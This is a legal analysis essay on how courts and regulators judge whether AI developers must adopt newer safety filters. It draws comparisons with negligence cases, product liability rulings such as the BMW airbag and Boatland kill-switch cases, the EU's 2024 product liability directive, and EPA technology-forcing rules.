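The case also gives little support for a duty to adopt the newest safeguard. Ophthalmologists already gave the pressure test to patients over 40, so the court was extending a proven precaution to younger patients. A comparable AI developer might run a well-tested weapons filter in its consumer app but switch it off for business customers because few of them misuse the model. A court that followed Helling could find the developer negligent for failing to use something that already worked, as the tugs' owner had, even if every competitor did the same. Both American decisions show that a proven-effective standard can require more than common practice.

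### How long an employer may rely on a code

English judges have dealt with changing knowledge mostly in claims by workers, whose employers may follow an accepted practice for years while evidence builds that it is unsafe. In Stokes v GKN (1968), a tool setter's widow sued after he died of scrotal cancer caused by years of contact with oil at work. The employer was liable because the factory's medical officer had known of the danger but had neither warned the men nor arranged regular examinations.

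According to Brightmine, the judge in *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold (Bolts and Nuts) Ltd* (1968) held that a reasonable employer may follow a recognised practice unless it is clearly bad. But the employer must keep reasonably up to date with developing knowledge and not be too slow to apply it. An employer that knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than average precautions.

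In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court had to decide when these duties began. Mrs Baker worked in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory, where noise averaging between 85 and 90 decibels over an eight-hour day from 1971 to 1989 damaged her hearing. A 1972 government code of practice recommended a limit of 90 decibels, so her employer had complied with official advice. Because the decibel scale is logarithmic, noise at 90 decibels carries about three times the energy of noise at 85.

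By three votes to two, the court held that an average employer could rely on the code until 1988, when a consultation document made a proposed European limit generally known. The majority then allowed employers two more years to introduce protective measures, instead of the Court of Appeal's six to nine months. The average employer was therefore not liable in negligence before January 1, 1990, and Mrs Baker lost.

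The code did not protect two other companies, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, once they knew that noise below the official limit would harm some workers. They understood this by the beginning of 1983 and had the same two years to act, so they were potentially liable from the beginning of 1985, five years before their less informed competitors.

Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke would have held all the employers liable from the late 1970s. They thought that employers should have recognised the danger from the code itself and other material available by 1976, and that ear protection would not have been unduly expensive. The judges disagreed mainly about how closely an ordinary firm must read the evidence behind an official limit. The majority asked whether the guidance was clear enough for a prudent employer to trust, and did not expect each employer to check the statistics.

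A frontier AI developer would find it hard to claim the position of the average employer. It tests its own models before release and watches how people use them, so it may know about a weakness that no competitor or official has seen. If its tests showed that Safeguard A failed on the new model, it could not safely rely on A still being common practice. It would have to respond to what it knew, but it might not have to install B, since it could instead limit access to the model or delay the release.

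A developer would probably be allowed less time to respond, too. Two years may be reasonable for a factory that has to measure noise, buy ear protection and persuade people to wear it, but a developer that took that long to replace a failing filter might already have retired the model.

Ramakrishnan warns, however, that the prospect of liability discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society relies on them to find those risks. In Baker, for example, the two companies that had learned more were exposed to claims for five extra years. The duty to keep abreast reduces the advantage of ignorance, since a company cannot ignore a published jailbreak. But it does little to make a company run an expensive experiment whose results nobody else would know about. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability needs support from regulation, with officials or independent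 experts checking that developers investigate properly.

### Whether AI developers deserve the same deference

None of these judges set out a test for when to defer to custom. But together their decisions suggest that courts defer more readily when choosing a precaution takes expertise they lack, when the practice is settled, and when the people who set it do not profit from putting others at risk.

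Expertise explains much of the difference between Bolam and Helling. A jury could not easily decide whether the benefit of a relaxant drug was worth the risk, whereas the Washington court thought the eye test involved no such judgment. AI developers have a good claim to deference on many technical questions because they know more than a judge about how a filter works and what else changes when they replace it.

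But they know more about building safeguards than about predicting how much harm the safeguards will prevent. Choi cites the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, which notes a lack of consensus on how to measure AI risks. Some choices also require little technical knowledge to judge. A jury could understand why a company should switch on a filter it already owns and has tested.

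A practice does not need unanimous support to count as settled. The Bolam test protects a doctor on either side of a professional disagreement, and Choi argues that a customary standard may suit AI developers because it would also leave room for different approaches. Developers' methods change quickly, so courts would struggle to set a single standard of reasonable care for every kind of company and use. Under a customary standard, experts would have to testify about what the industry actually does, and a company would still be liable for an obviously unacceptable practice. Choi suggests compiling a list of such practices, as the Federal Trade Commission and the Center for Internet Security have begun to do for cybersecurity.

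His proposal would make more of the industry's methods public, but it assumes that practitioners have had time to form a responsible opinion. Doctors who prefer a minority treatment can usually point to patients they have treated with it. A group of developers that prefers a three-month-old filter has much less evidence, and most of it may be confidential. The industry is also small. If it had five companies and three copied the same untested method, that method would already be majority practice. Refusal training and some form of filtering are probably settled enough for a court to treat as custom, but the choice between two particular filters is not. Published company frameworks may help to establish what else counts as custom.

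A conflict of interest is the strongest reason not to defer to common practice. The tugs' owner would have had to pay for radios to protect barges and coal that belonged to other people. The knitting companies had a conflict too, since quieter machinery and ear protection cost them money, while it was the workers who lost their hearing. Yet the UK Supreme Court could let ordinary employers rely on the 90-decibel limit because a government department had recommended it. If the factories had agreed on the same limit among themselves, the argument for relying on it would have been much weaker.

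AI developers bear the burden of stronger safeguards, which use computing power and lose customers when the model refuses harmless requests. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have used the model. Unlike a barge company, which could have asked for a working radio in its towing contract, such victims have no contract in which to ask for a better filter. *Catastrophic Liability* adds that competition encourages companies to advance their models' capabilities at the expense of thorough safety work. Developers have their own reasons to prevent harm, including their reputations and the cost of lawsuits, but those reasons are weakest for a catastrophe whose damages the company could never pay.

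For these reasons, courts should treat frontier AI developers more like tug owners than doctors, and accept common practice as evidence of care but not as a defence in itself. An official code would support a developer's case more strongly than common practice, provided that someone other than the developers had set its limits. The noise code remained a safe guide for an average employer for about sixteen years, but an AI code could become unreliable within months if a new attack defeated the safeguards it recommended. A developer that knew of the attack could not wait for the code to be updated.

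## When a better safeguard counts as available in product liability

Unlike negligence, which concerns the company's conduct, product liability concerns the product. A maker can be liable for a defective design even if it followed the practice of careful competitors, so a developer that kept Safeguard A would gain less from showing that most of its rivals used the same kind of filter. But the injured person usually has to show that a safer design was possible when the product went on sale. The outcome may then depend on whether the company could have used Safeguard B at that time or whether it was still only a promising idea.

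### The airbag judgment

On 24 April 2003, both side airbags on the driver's side of a BMW went off without a collision. The driver said he had hit a pothole or swerved onto the unpaved verge. He alleged that the airbags injured his carotid artery and that he later had a stroke. Two courts rejected his claim against the manufacturer, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof, overturned that result in *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009).

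An expert had testified that such errors could be prevented by ultrasonic sensors around the car, which would check whether it had touched an object before the airbags fired. The appeal court thought this too elaborate and expensive, and said it was not the state of the art. The Bundesgerichtshof found that reasoning contradictory, because a measure that is technically possible cannot lie beyond the state of science and technology. It suspected that the lower court had confused the state of the art with usual practice in the car industry.

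The judges held that a manufacturer must take the precautions that the latest science and technology make possible when the product goes on sale, and that common practice may fall short of this. But they limited the duty to solutions that are ready for practical use according to the settled knowledge of specialists. A safer design normally meets that test only if it is ready for series production. A manufacturer does not have to adopt a design that exists only on paper or is still being tested.

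The precaution must also be reasonable. Courts weigh production costs, buyers' habits, the sales prospects of the altered product and the ratio of cost to benefit. They expect more when a product endangers life or health than when it endangers only property.

The phrase "latest science and technology" resembles the strictest of the three levels in the Kalkar decision, but the readiness requirement brings the duty closer to the middle one. Under a proven-effective standard, BMW could have waited until other cars had used the sensors successfully for years. If the law required whatever the newest research suggested, BMW might have had to fit them as soon as an engineer demonstrated a working set. Under the airbag rule, a manufacturer may have to be the first to use a safer design, but only once its trials are over. The Bundesgerichtshof did not decide whether the sensors had reached that point,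 and sent the case back for further findings.

Austria's Supreme Court applied the same rule in 2010 to a car that caught fire in a garage 10 to 15 minutes after the driver parked it. The fire had almost certainly started at the parking heater, whose hot, flexible exhaust pipe ran close to rubber hoses and containers of hydraulic oil. The lower courts rejected the claim because other carmakers installed their heaters in the same way. The Supreme Court set those decisions aside and pointed to simple remedies, such as fastening the pipe or adding a metal shield. Spitzer (2010), in *Haftung des Autoherstellers für eine „brandgefährliche“ Standheizung*, approved of the result, arguing that an industry's customs cannot set the standard by which courts judge it.

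Safeguard B would probably fail the airbag test today. Another developer's own results are not settled knowledge among specialists, even if that developer already runs B in its products. If independent testers confirmed the results and B worked with other companies' models, the company could no longer defend Safeguard A by pointing out that most of the industry had not switched.

### Reasonable alternative designs in the United States

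American lawyers call the safer version a reasonable alternative design. It is central to section 2(b) of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts on product liability, which vLex's *Alternative Approaches To Alternative Design* describes as the Restatement's most notable and controversial feature. The claimant must show that such a design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and, according to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*, that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe".

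Twerski and Henderson, the two law professors who drafted the section, explain its wording in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009). They wanted to capture Learned Hand's test for negligence, under which the claimant points to a precaution that the defendant could have taken at acceptable cost. They left out the word "negligence" because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability. They write that design claims in the overwhelming majority of states reach a jury only if the claimant has plausible evidence of a reasonable alternative.

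They were defending their own work, and the law is less uniform than that suggests. The older test asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half the states have abolished or restricted this test in favour of weighing a product's risks against its usefulness. Pennsylvania's highest court, in an opinion on the Pennsylvania Courts website, declined to adopt the Restatement's product liability rules. Where the older test still applies, a person injured by an AI model might win without mentioning Safeguard B, provided the court treats the model as a product.

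Even under the Restatement, a maker's design is not automatically defective just because a better one exists, as a model jury instruction from the New Jersey Courts makes explicit. The claimant would have to show both that B was better and that a model protected only by A was not reasonably safe.

### A kill switch that nobody could buy

The Texas Supreme Court's *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey* (1980) concerned the death of Samuel Bailey in May 1973. His fishing boat hit a partly submerged stump and threw him into the water. The propeller killed him, either as he fell or when the boat circled back with its motor still running. His family argued that the boat should have had a kill switch, which stops the motor when a cord attached to the driver pulls loose.

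Racing boats had used homemade kill switches for 30 years. George Horton began work on a commercial model, the "Quick Kill", in November 1972 and applied for a patent in January 1973. Boatland assembled and sold Bailey's boat that March. But Horton kept his idea to himself until he obtained the patent in 1974, and witnesses for Boatland testified that nobody sold a kill switch before then. By the time of the trial, Boatland was installing them itself. The jury did not find the boat defective, and the Texas Supreme Court restored the judgment for Boatland.

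The family had argued that evidence about the market in 1973 showed only industry custom, which was irrelevant in a strict liability case. The court distinguished custom from the state of the art, which it described as the "technological environment" at the time of manufacture, including scientific knowledge, economic feasibility and the practicalities of applying an idea. A claimant's best evidence is that somebody was already using the safer design, but evidence that a maker could have developed it also counts. The defendant may answer that an invention existed but would have taken more time to apply.

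The Texas judges treated feasibility as a matter of degree, so the more practical and affordable the alternative was, the more likely a jury would be to call the product defective. The Bundesgerichtshof set a threshold that an alternative design normally has to meet. A Texas jury could therefore give Safeguard B some weight even without independent tests, while a German court might disregard it.

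Justice Campbell, dissenting in *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey*, argued that the court should have considered what the boat's manufacturer could do. If a retailer could not buy a kill switch only because manufacturers chose not to supply one, the manufacturers would be setting their own standard. Ausness, in *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!* (2012), thinks the decision was right for a retailer that probably could not have developed the device, but views large manufacturers differently. A frontier AI developer resembles a large manufacturer because it builds its own filters, so it could not easily defend itself by saying that nobody sold the better safeguard.

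Texas has since become stricter with claimants, who must now prove that a safer alternative design existed, according to CLM's *Texas Product Liability Resources*. They also need evidence about cost. Lexplug's *Smith v. Aqua-Flo, Inc* summarises a Texas appeal in which an expert testified that a pressure-sensitive shut-off was technologically available in 1980. The claimants lost on that point because he offered no evidence that it was economically feasible. A claimant who relied on Safeguard B would similarly have to estimate how much extra computing time it would need and how many harmless answers it would block.

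### Whether the claimant needs a working prototype

In Maxted v. Pacific Car & Foundry, a 1974 Wyoming case, a driver lost control of a truck loaded with logs and argued that it should have had a device for releasing its trailer in an emergency. No truck maker had ever used one, so his expert offered a drawing and a small-scale model. The court rejected this evidence because nobody had tested the device or shown that it was feasible. Ausness points out that a machine that works as a small model may behave quite differently at full size.

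The Restatement is less demanding. According to FindLaw, its commentary requires a practical and technologically feasible alternative, but not a prototype. Ausness also argues that the alternative can be hypothetical, but he would require the claimant to prove that it was technologically and commercially feasible.

Evidence from a neighbouring industry can help show that a safeguard was feasible. In Hillrichs v. Avco (Iowa, 1994), the rollers of a corn-picking machine caught a farmer's hand. No corn picker on the market had an emergency stop, but printing presses and other machines with rollers did, and an emergency stop would have cost less than $50. The court upheld a judgment for the farmer on the injuries that a faster stop would have prevented. Similarly, if banks had used a method like Safeguard B for years to screen messages for fraud, that record could help show that the method was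 feasible for AI. It would be weaker evidence of how well B resists attackers who want help with a weapon.

A device can also be on sale without being good enough. In Caterpillar Tractor v. Beck (Alaska, 1979), a front-end loader made in 1964 had rolled over and crushed its driver. Other companies had sold protective frames for such machines since 1961. Caterpillar replied that those frames were too weak, and that it had begun testing its own only in 1966 and fitted them from 1969. The Alaska Supreme Court told juries to consider the alternative's mechanical feasibility, its cost and any adverse effects on the product or its users. In Murphy v. Chestnut Mountain Lodge (Illinois, 1984), a case about ski bindings, the defence expert had tested several anti-friction devices then in development and found them unworkable or ineffective. An AI developer that had tried Safeguard B and recorded its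 failures would have similar evidence, while one that had never tried it would have to rely on general doubts.

A prototype is much easier to produce for software than for a truck. An expert could build B from its published description and run it on the conversation that led to the injury. If B blocked the harmful answer, the claimant would have good evidence on causation too. But the Restatement's commentary requires courts to consider the alternative's overall safety, not just its effect in one accident. The expert would therefore also have to test B on other requests, to check whether it let through any that A would have stopped.

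### Not knowing of a risk and not knowing how to prevent it

The development-risk defence in the European product liability directive depends on what a producer could have discovered by the time of sale. The leading case is the European Court of Justice's 1997 decision in Commission v United Kingdom (C-300/95). The European Commission complained that the British statute made the defence too easy because it referred to what a producer of similar goods might be expected to discover. The court dismissed the complaint because British judges could still interpret the statute in line with the directive. But it held that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced in existence, provided it was accessible, whatever the practice of the producer's industry.

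Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, illustrated accessibility with a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in a local journal in Chinese. A European producer could not be expected to know of that work, though it would have to know of a study in an international English-language journal. Spitzer emphasises Tesauro's point that once a single critical opinion circulates among scientists, the risk is no longer unforeseeable, even if most experts disagree. The Austrian Supreme Court (OGH) has also taken a strict view. In OGH (2024), it confirmed that the producer must prove its defence. It had already held in 2010 that a particular company's lack of access does not matter if the knowledge was accessible in general.

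American courts reached a roughly similar position after a dispute about warnings. In Beshada v. Johns-Manville (1982), New Jersey's highest court refused to let asbestos companies argue that nobody had known of the danger. Two years later, in Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories, it allowed a drug company to make that argument about an antibiotic that stained children's teeth. Most courts have followed Feldman. Ausness uses the case to show how hard it is to date a discovery. A 1956 study found the drug in the growing bones and teeth of mice, later studies found fluorescence in patients, and the link to permanent staining became clear only in 1963. The court left the jury to decide when the company should have known. A court that followed Tesauro's remark might choose an earlier date.

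The airbag case shows how narrow the European defence is. BMW had recalled an earlier version of the model in 1999 because its side airbags could go off by mistake. It then changed the control software and believed it had solved the problem. The Bundesgerichtshof held that the defence concerns the general danger of a design. BMW had known of that danger, so its mistaken belief that it had fixed the problem was not enough to establish the defence.

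By the same reasoning, the defence would rarely help a developer whose filter failed against a new jailbreak. The jailbreak might have been unknown when the model went on sale, but the industry has known for years that users can get round filters. Passing an earlier test would not be enough to establish the defence either. In *Produkthaftung* (2013), the Bundesgerichtshof considered a water heater that exploded two days after a customer bought it and installed it himself. The heater carried a German safety mark and a sample later passed an inspection, but neither fact proved that the danger could not have been discovered.

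The importer still won a new hearing. The appeal court had called the heater defective because an explosion was theoretically possible, and assumed that a water sensor or pressure valve would easily have prevented it. The Bundesgerichtshof replied that a theoretical danger is not a defect, and that experts must establish which precautions were necessary. On this reasoning, a judge could not assume that Safeguard B would have made a model safe, or call the model defective merely because some jailbreak might exist.

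Showing that a risk was known therefore takes less evidence than showing that a remedy was available. One credible paper on how to defeat Safeguard A may rule out the defence, but one developer's claim that Safeguard B works does not make B available. A company can easily know of a weakness that no available safeguard can fix. German lawyers call this a development gap. The Bundesgerichtshof requires courts in such cases to weigh the kind, extent and likelihood of the harm against the product's benefits and decide whether it may be sold at all. If it may, the maker must normally warn users, but warnings do little to prevent deliberate misuse by the users themselves.

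Most American courts will not find a product's design defective if no safer alternative existed. New Jersey's highest court held in O'Brien v. Muskin (1983) that a jury could find a swimming pool defective even if no safer lining existed, but the legislature soon replaced that rule. A claimant suing over an AI model might therefore propose the same model with restricted access to tools as the alternative design. The developer would reply that this is a different and less useful product.

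### The European directive for software

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the European product liability rules of 1985. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states must transpose it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The old rules continue to govern earlier products, though an existing product can count as new if it is substantially modified.

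The new directive keeps the development-risk defence but changes the relevant date. The producer must show that the defect was undiscoverable when the product went on sale or while the product remained under its control. A developer that runs its model on its own servers and can update it at any time keeps control long after release. If researchers publish a way past Safeguard A six months after release, the developer cannot rely on what was known on the release date. A company that sells copies of its model and gives up control may have a stronger defence.

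The directive also provides that a product is not defective solely because a better product or update is already on the market or appears later. So publishing Safeguard B would not by itself make a model with Safeguard A defective. But a missing update can be a defect if the product needed it to remain safe and the manufacturer could have supplied it.

National law can still remove the defence. Under the 1985 rules, Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products, and Spain excluded it for food and medicines. The new directive lets member states keep such exceptions and create new ones for specific categories of product, provided the new exceptions are proportionate and serve a public interest. A developer that sells the same model across the EU may therefore have the defence in some countries but not in others.

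### What "ready for series production" means for a filter

A car part goes through design, testing and tooling before a factory can make thousands of copies, so its maker has usually learned a good deal about how it behaves by the time it is ready for production. A software company, however, can copy a filter to every server in a day. If a filter counted as ready once a company could install it, nearly every published filter would qualify immediately, and the exclusion of designs still in trials would have little effect.

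The airbag rule should therefore depend on when testing could be completed. The Bundesgerichtshof required settled knowledge as well as a usable design, and the Texas court allowed for the time needed to put an invention into practice. For Safeguard B, a court could reasonably ask whether anyone other than its inventor had tried to defeat it, whether it worked with the company's own model at full load, and how many harmless requests it blocked. The company could gather some of this evidence by running B alongside A and recording what B would have blocked, while only A actually blocked requests.

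Suppose the inventor published B on 1 March and the company released its model on 1 June. The company could have finished careful testing before the release if it takes eight weeks, but not if it takes five months. A company that made no attempt to test B should not benefit from its own delay, and a court could ask how long a competent developer would have needed. Tests of B on the inventor's own model would shorten that period only if the two models were similar enough.

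Speed of installation still matters, because the company can also remove a filter quickly if it causes trouble. That makes it less risky to try B alongside A, and perhaps a court should expect less evidence before the company does so. But quick installation does not justify replacing A with B before anyone knows what B misses.

### A rival's unpublished method

The "Quick Kill" existed when Boatland sold Bailey's boat, but only its inventor knew how it worked. Similarly, other companies can't copy a safeguard that a rival keeps secret, and under Commission v United Kingdom their liability depends on accessible knowledge. If a rival announced that it had a much better filter, they would learn that improvement is possible but not how to achieve it.

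That would not necessarily defeat a claim. Under the Texas decision, evidence that a company could have developed a safer design is relevant, and racing drivers had built their own kill switches long before Horton applied for his patent. If the idea behind a secret filter was well known and a competent team could have built something similar in a month, a jury might find the alternative feasible. A German court would be harder to persuade, because a filter the company still had to develop would not have been ready for use. Licensing could make the method available even if the details stayed confidential, provided the filter worked with another company's model and the terms were not abusive.

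The inventor has no such excuse. If it protects its consumer app with B but leaves B out of the version it sells to businesses, its own use is strong evidence that the safer design was feasible. Secrecy protects its competitors more than the inventor. It also creates the problem Justice Campbell identified, since an industry in which every company hid its best filters could keep the legal standard low. The new directive slightly reduces the advantage of secrecy. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. Such an order could reveal a better filter that the defendant had built but not used, though not one belonging to a rival outside the case.

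## How courts have reviewed rules that require new technology

If every company in an industry hides or neglects its best safeguards, injured people may struggle to prove that a safer design was available. A regulator can demand better safeguards from all of them at once. It may adopt a technology-forcing rule, which sets a target that technology in general use cannot yet meet. Companies can ask a court to strike the rule down, and the judges then check the regulator's evidence and reasoning instead of choosing the precaution themselves. American courts have reviewed such rules this way since the early 1970s, mostly in disputes about pollution, cars and factories.

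### The meaning of "adequately demonstrated"

Section 111 of the US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit pollution from new industrial plants. The limit must be achievable with the best system of emission reduction that the agency's head finds "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. Congress chose this wording as a compromise. The Senate had wanted the latest available technology, whether or not anyone used it routinely, and a House report had warned against purely theoretical or experimental methods.

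In 1971 the EPA limited the dust from new cement kilns to 0.30 pounds per ton of material fed into them. Manufacturers argued that existing plants had to be able to meet the limit before the EPA could call it demonstrated. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). Judge Leventhal wrote that the EPA may project from existing technology to what future plants can achieve, but may not rely on a "crystal ball". How far it may project depends partly on lead time, the period before companies must comply. The cement limit applied to new plants immediately, so the EPA had little room to project.

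The court still sent the rule back at first because of how the EPA had handled its evidence. The EPA had tested two plants but released the details only in April 1972, four months after adopting the limit. An engineer working for a manufacturer then recalculated one result as about 0.404 pounds per ton instead of the reported 0.202, which would exceed the limit. The EPA did not reply. The judges did not decide which figure was right, but they ruled that an agency may not rely on data its critics cannot check or ignore serious criticism of that data. The EPA then answered the objections, and the same court upheld the standards, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Train* (1975).

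The court examined the evidence in more detail in *Essex Chemical Corporation v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The EPA had limited new sulphuric acid plants to 4.0 pounds of sulphur dioxide per ton of acid, while the industry wanted 6.5. The best control system was common in Europe, but only one American plant used it when the EPA ran its tests. Those tests measured less than 2.0 pounds, but the judges gave these results little weight because the plant was running at about 52 per cent of capacity. They also discounted the European figures because nobody had recorded the capacity at which those plants were running.

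The court relied on the operator's own records to uphold the 4.0-pound limit. Nineteen readings taken near full capacity averaged about 4.6 pounds, and the court counted only three that met the limit. It still upheld the limit because Congress wanted new plants to control pollution as far as practicable. The court held that the system must be reasonably reliable and efficient, but that the numerical limit may be stricter than what the industry routinely achieves. A regulator could therefore require AI developers to get better results from a filter than most of them do now, provided the filter itself works.

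However, the court sent back the part of the EPA's rule covering plants that recycle waste acid. One such plant easily met the limit at full load with a scrubber, a device that washes pollutants out of exhaust gas. But the scrubber left up to 52 pounds of liquid waste for each ton of acid, or about 18 tons a day at a large plant, and the EPA had said little more than that operators would have to think about disposal. The court reasoned that a system that cleans the air by polluting water may not be the best one. An AI regulator would similarly have to count the harmless questions that a stricter filter blocks.

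In both 1973 cases the judges also objected to limits that made no exception for start-up or unavoidable breakdowns. A rule that a filter must never let through a harmful answer would probably meet the same objection. A rule that set a maximum failure rate on a stated test would be easier to defend.

### Projecting from pilot plants

In the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), environmentalists and electric utilities both challenged the EPA's 1979 limits for coal-fired power plants. The EPA required most new plants to remove 90 per cent of their sulphur dioxide, but allowed 70 per cent where emissions were already low. It chose the lower figure partly to encourage dry scrubbing, a cheaper method that had worked in pilot plants but that no utility was yet using at full scale. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary (1981), the court found this aim reasonable and within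 the EPA's powers. The limit did not depend on dry scrubbing, because established wet scrubbers could also remove 70 per cent.

The utilities complained that few wet scrubbers removed 90 per cent consistently. The judges replied that the EPA may hold an industry to improved design and operation if substantial evidence shows that the improvements are feasible and sufficient to meet the limit. Pilot results can be part of that evidence, but the agency must explain why a full-size plant should perform as well. In Essex, for example, an existing scrubber on a coal plant had nearly met the sulphur limit. The court accepted the limit because the EPA also had prototype results and guarantees from equipment makers for plants under construction.

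A regulator that wanted every developer to match Safeguard B's results could use the inventor's data, but it would also need the same independent tests of B that a court would want in a product liability case, because the inventor might profit if the regulator required B. The EPA used one operator's readings, but nobody disputed their accuracy, and the operator had little reason to make its plant look cleaner than it was, since clean results would support a stricter limit. A guarantee from B's inventor, with a penalty if B failed, would add some support.

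### The dispute over carbon capture

The EPA's most ambitious recent use of section 111 was a carbon dioxide rule issued in April 2024. According to EPA's *BSER At-A-Glance* (2024), coal-fired units that planned to operate in 2039 or later had until 1 January 2032 to meet a limit based on capturing 90 per cent of their carbon dioxide. New gas plants that ran most of the time faced a similar requirement. EPA's *Supporting Information* described the controls as "proven and cost-effective".

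The EPA's main examples were Boundary Dam in Saskatchewan and Petra Nova in Texas, which had both captured carbon dioxide from coal plants on a commercial scale. Opponents answered that Boundary Dam had often fallen short of its target and that Petra Nova treated only part of one unit's exhaust. In July 2024 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the rule, and in October the Supreme Court also refused, but neither court gave a final ruling on the evidence.

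After a change of government, the EPA reversed its position and signed a partial repeal on 14 September 2026, effective 16 November. National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) reports the EPA's findings that 90 per cent capture was not adequately demonstrated, that it cost too much, and that the infrastructure was unlikely to be ready by 2032. An EPA fact sheet (2026) says the technology is not available "at the scale and pace required". Some rules for new plants remain, including a 2015 standard based on partial capture, but the EPA has proposed repealing them too.

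Environmental groups challenged the repeal within hours of its publication on 17 September. Twenty-one states and several cities followed on 1 October, according to Boston 25 News' *States and cities sue over Trump's EPA eliminating rule that limits emissions*. *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States* (Jones, 2026) reports that no court had ruled on the merits by 3 November. Comments published by the California Attorney General argue that 90 per cent capture is adequately demonstrated and its cost reasonable, but a letter from opposing states, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2025), disputes both points.

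The two sides are looking at much the same projects, but they disagree about how closely an example must match the plants a rule will cover and how much can change in eight years. Some of that change is outside a power company's control, because capturing carbon dioxide on this scale also requires somebody to build pipelines and storage sites. An AI rule would raise this problem less often, because a developer can install a filter on its own computers. The problem could still arise if the rule required outside experts to test each filter and there were too few of them.

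Since the Supreme Court's Loper Bright decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute, but they still defer somewhat to its technical findings. National Law Review suggests that the EPA gained a tactical advantage by basing the repeal mainly on such findings. The same deference would have helped the 2024 rule. A court could have accepted the old finding and could now accept the new one without contradicting itself, if each had enough support. A phrase like "adequately demonstrated" therefore gives companies less certainty than it seems to, even when the technology has barely changed.

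### The average of the better plants and the single best plant

The Clean Water Act of 1972 originally required factories to meet limits based on the "best practicable" technology by 1977 and on the "best available" technology by 1983. The Supreme Court explained in EPA v. National Crushed Stone Association (1980) that the EPA generally bases the "best practicable" limits on the average of the best existing performance by plants of various sizes and ages. In setting these limits, the EPA also compares the total cost with the expected reduction in pollution.

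The EPA can base the second level on the performance of a single plant. A federal appeals court confirmed this in Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA (1989), writing that Congress intended these limits to reflect the single best performer in an industry. The EPA must still consider cost and decide whether the industry can afford the technology, but it does not have to balance cost against benefit in the same way. If every plant in an industry performs badly, the EPA can look to another industry for a better method.

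As a hypothetical example of the difference, suppose five AI developers run their filters against the same 1,000 attacks, and the filters let through 1, 2, 3, 8 and 20 of them. A regulator that averaged the best three results would set the limit at 2. Two developers would already comply and the other three would have to improve, so even this milder limit would be stricter than common practice. A regulator that used only the best result would set the limit at 1, and four of the five would have to improve.

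The stricter limit depends on a single result, which may not be reliable. A filter might do well because its developer's model is unusually cautious, or because it was tested on attacks it happened to be good at blocking. The EPA deals with differences between factories by dividing industries into categories, which is harder to do with five companies. Under either limit, a factory may use any method that meets it. An AI developer could likewise keep Safeguard A, if it improved A enough, instead of copying a rival's filter.

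### Airbags and vinyl chloride

Chrysler v. Department of Transportation (1972) was an early test of whether a US regulator may require a device that is still being developed. The department had issued a rule requiring all new cars from August 1975 to protect people in a crash without any action on their part, which in practice meant airbags. Carmakers told the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that airbags were not ready and that the law allowed only standards based on existing technology. The court held that Congress had let the department require improvements to existing technology or the development of new technology, and had not limited it to fully developed devices.

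The carmakers nevertheless won a delay because the statute required objective standards, and the department had specified the crash-test dummies so loosely that two could behave differently in identical crashes. A car could therefore pass the manufacturer's test and fail the government's. The court made the department write a more precise specification and then allow a reasonable time for compliance. The same objection would apply to an AI rule that required developers to resist "expert attackers" without specifying how skilled the attackers were or how long they had.

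Airbags took much longer to arrive than the department had planned. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with them in the mid-1970s, and successive governments postponed the requirement. In 1981 the department dropped it because carmakers planned to comply by installing automatic seat belts that people could detach. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983). The Court held that the department should at least have considered requiring airbags, and that an agency needs a reasoned explanation for withdrawing a safety rule as well as for adopting one. The challengers to the carbon-capture repeal can use the same principle against the EPA.

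Congress required front airbags in cars from the 1998 model year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration later estimated that they had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017. But the manufacturers' early warnings that airbags could injure people were partly right. Bags that inflated with too much force killed nearly 300 people between 1990 and 2008, many of them children. Later designs inflate more gently. Engineers had another twenty years to work on those designs, so their success doesn't prove that the 1975 deadline was realistic.

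The plastics industry adapted much faster. In early 1974 the chemical company B.F. Goodrich reported that workers exposed to vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC, had died of a rare liver cancer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted exposure from 500 parts per million to 50 as an emergency measure, and that October to an average of 1 over an eight-hour day. Manufacturers said they could not meet that limit. According to a study done for the industry, up to 2.2 million jobs could disappear if PVC production stopped.

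The Second Circuit upheld the exposure limit in Society of the Plastics Industry v. OSHA (1975). Retired Supreme Court Justice Tom Clark, who wrote the opinion, accepted that OSHA could require technology that companies had not yet fully developed. He thought the industry had underestimated what it could do. Workers could also wear respirators where engineering alone did not bring exposure below the limit.

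Most plants met the limit within about 18 months, and PVC production continued to grow. Goodrich developed a way to strip leftover gas from the plastic and licensed it to competitors. A consultant for OSHA had predicted that compliance would cost the industry about $1 billion, but in 1995 the congressional Office of Technology Assessment put actual spending below $300 million. The case is a good reason to discount an industry's claim that it cannot comply. But it is a favourite example of supporters of strict regulation, and regulators can also be too optimistic.

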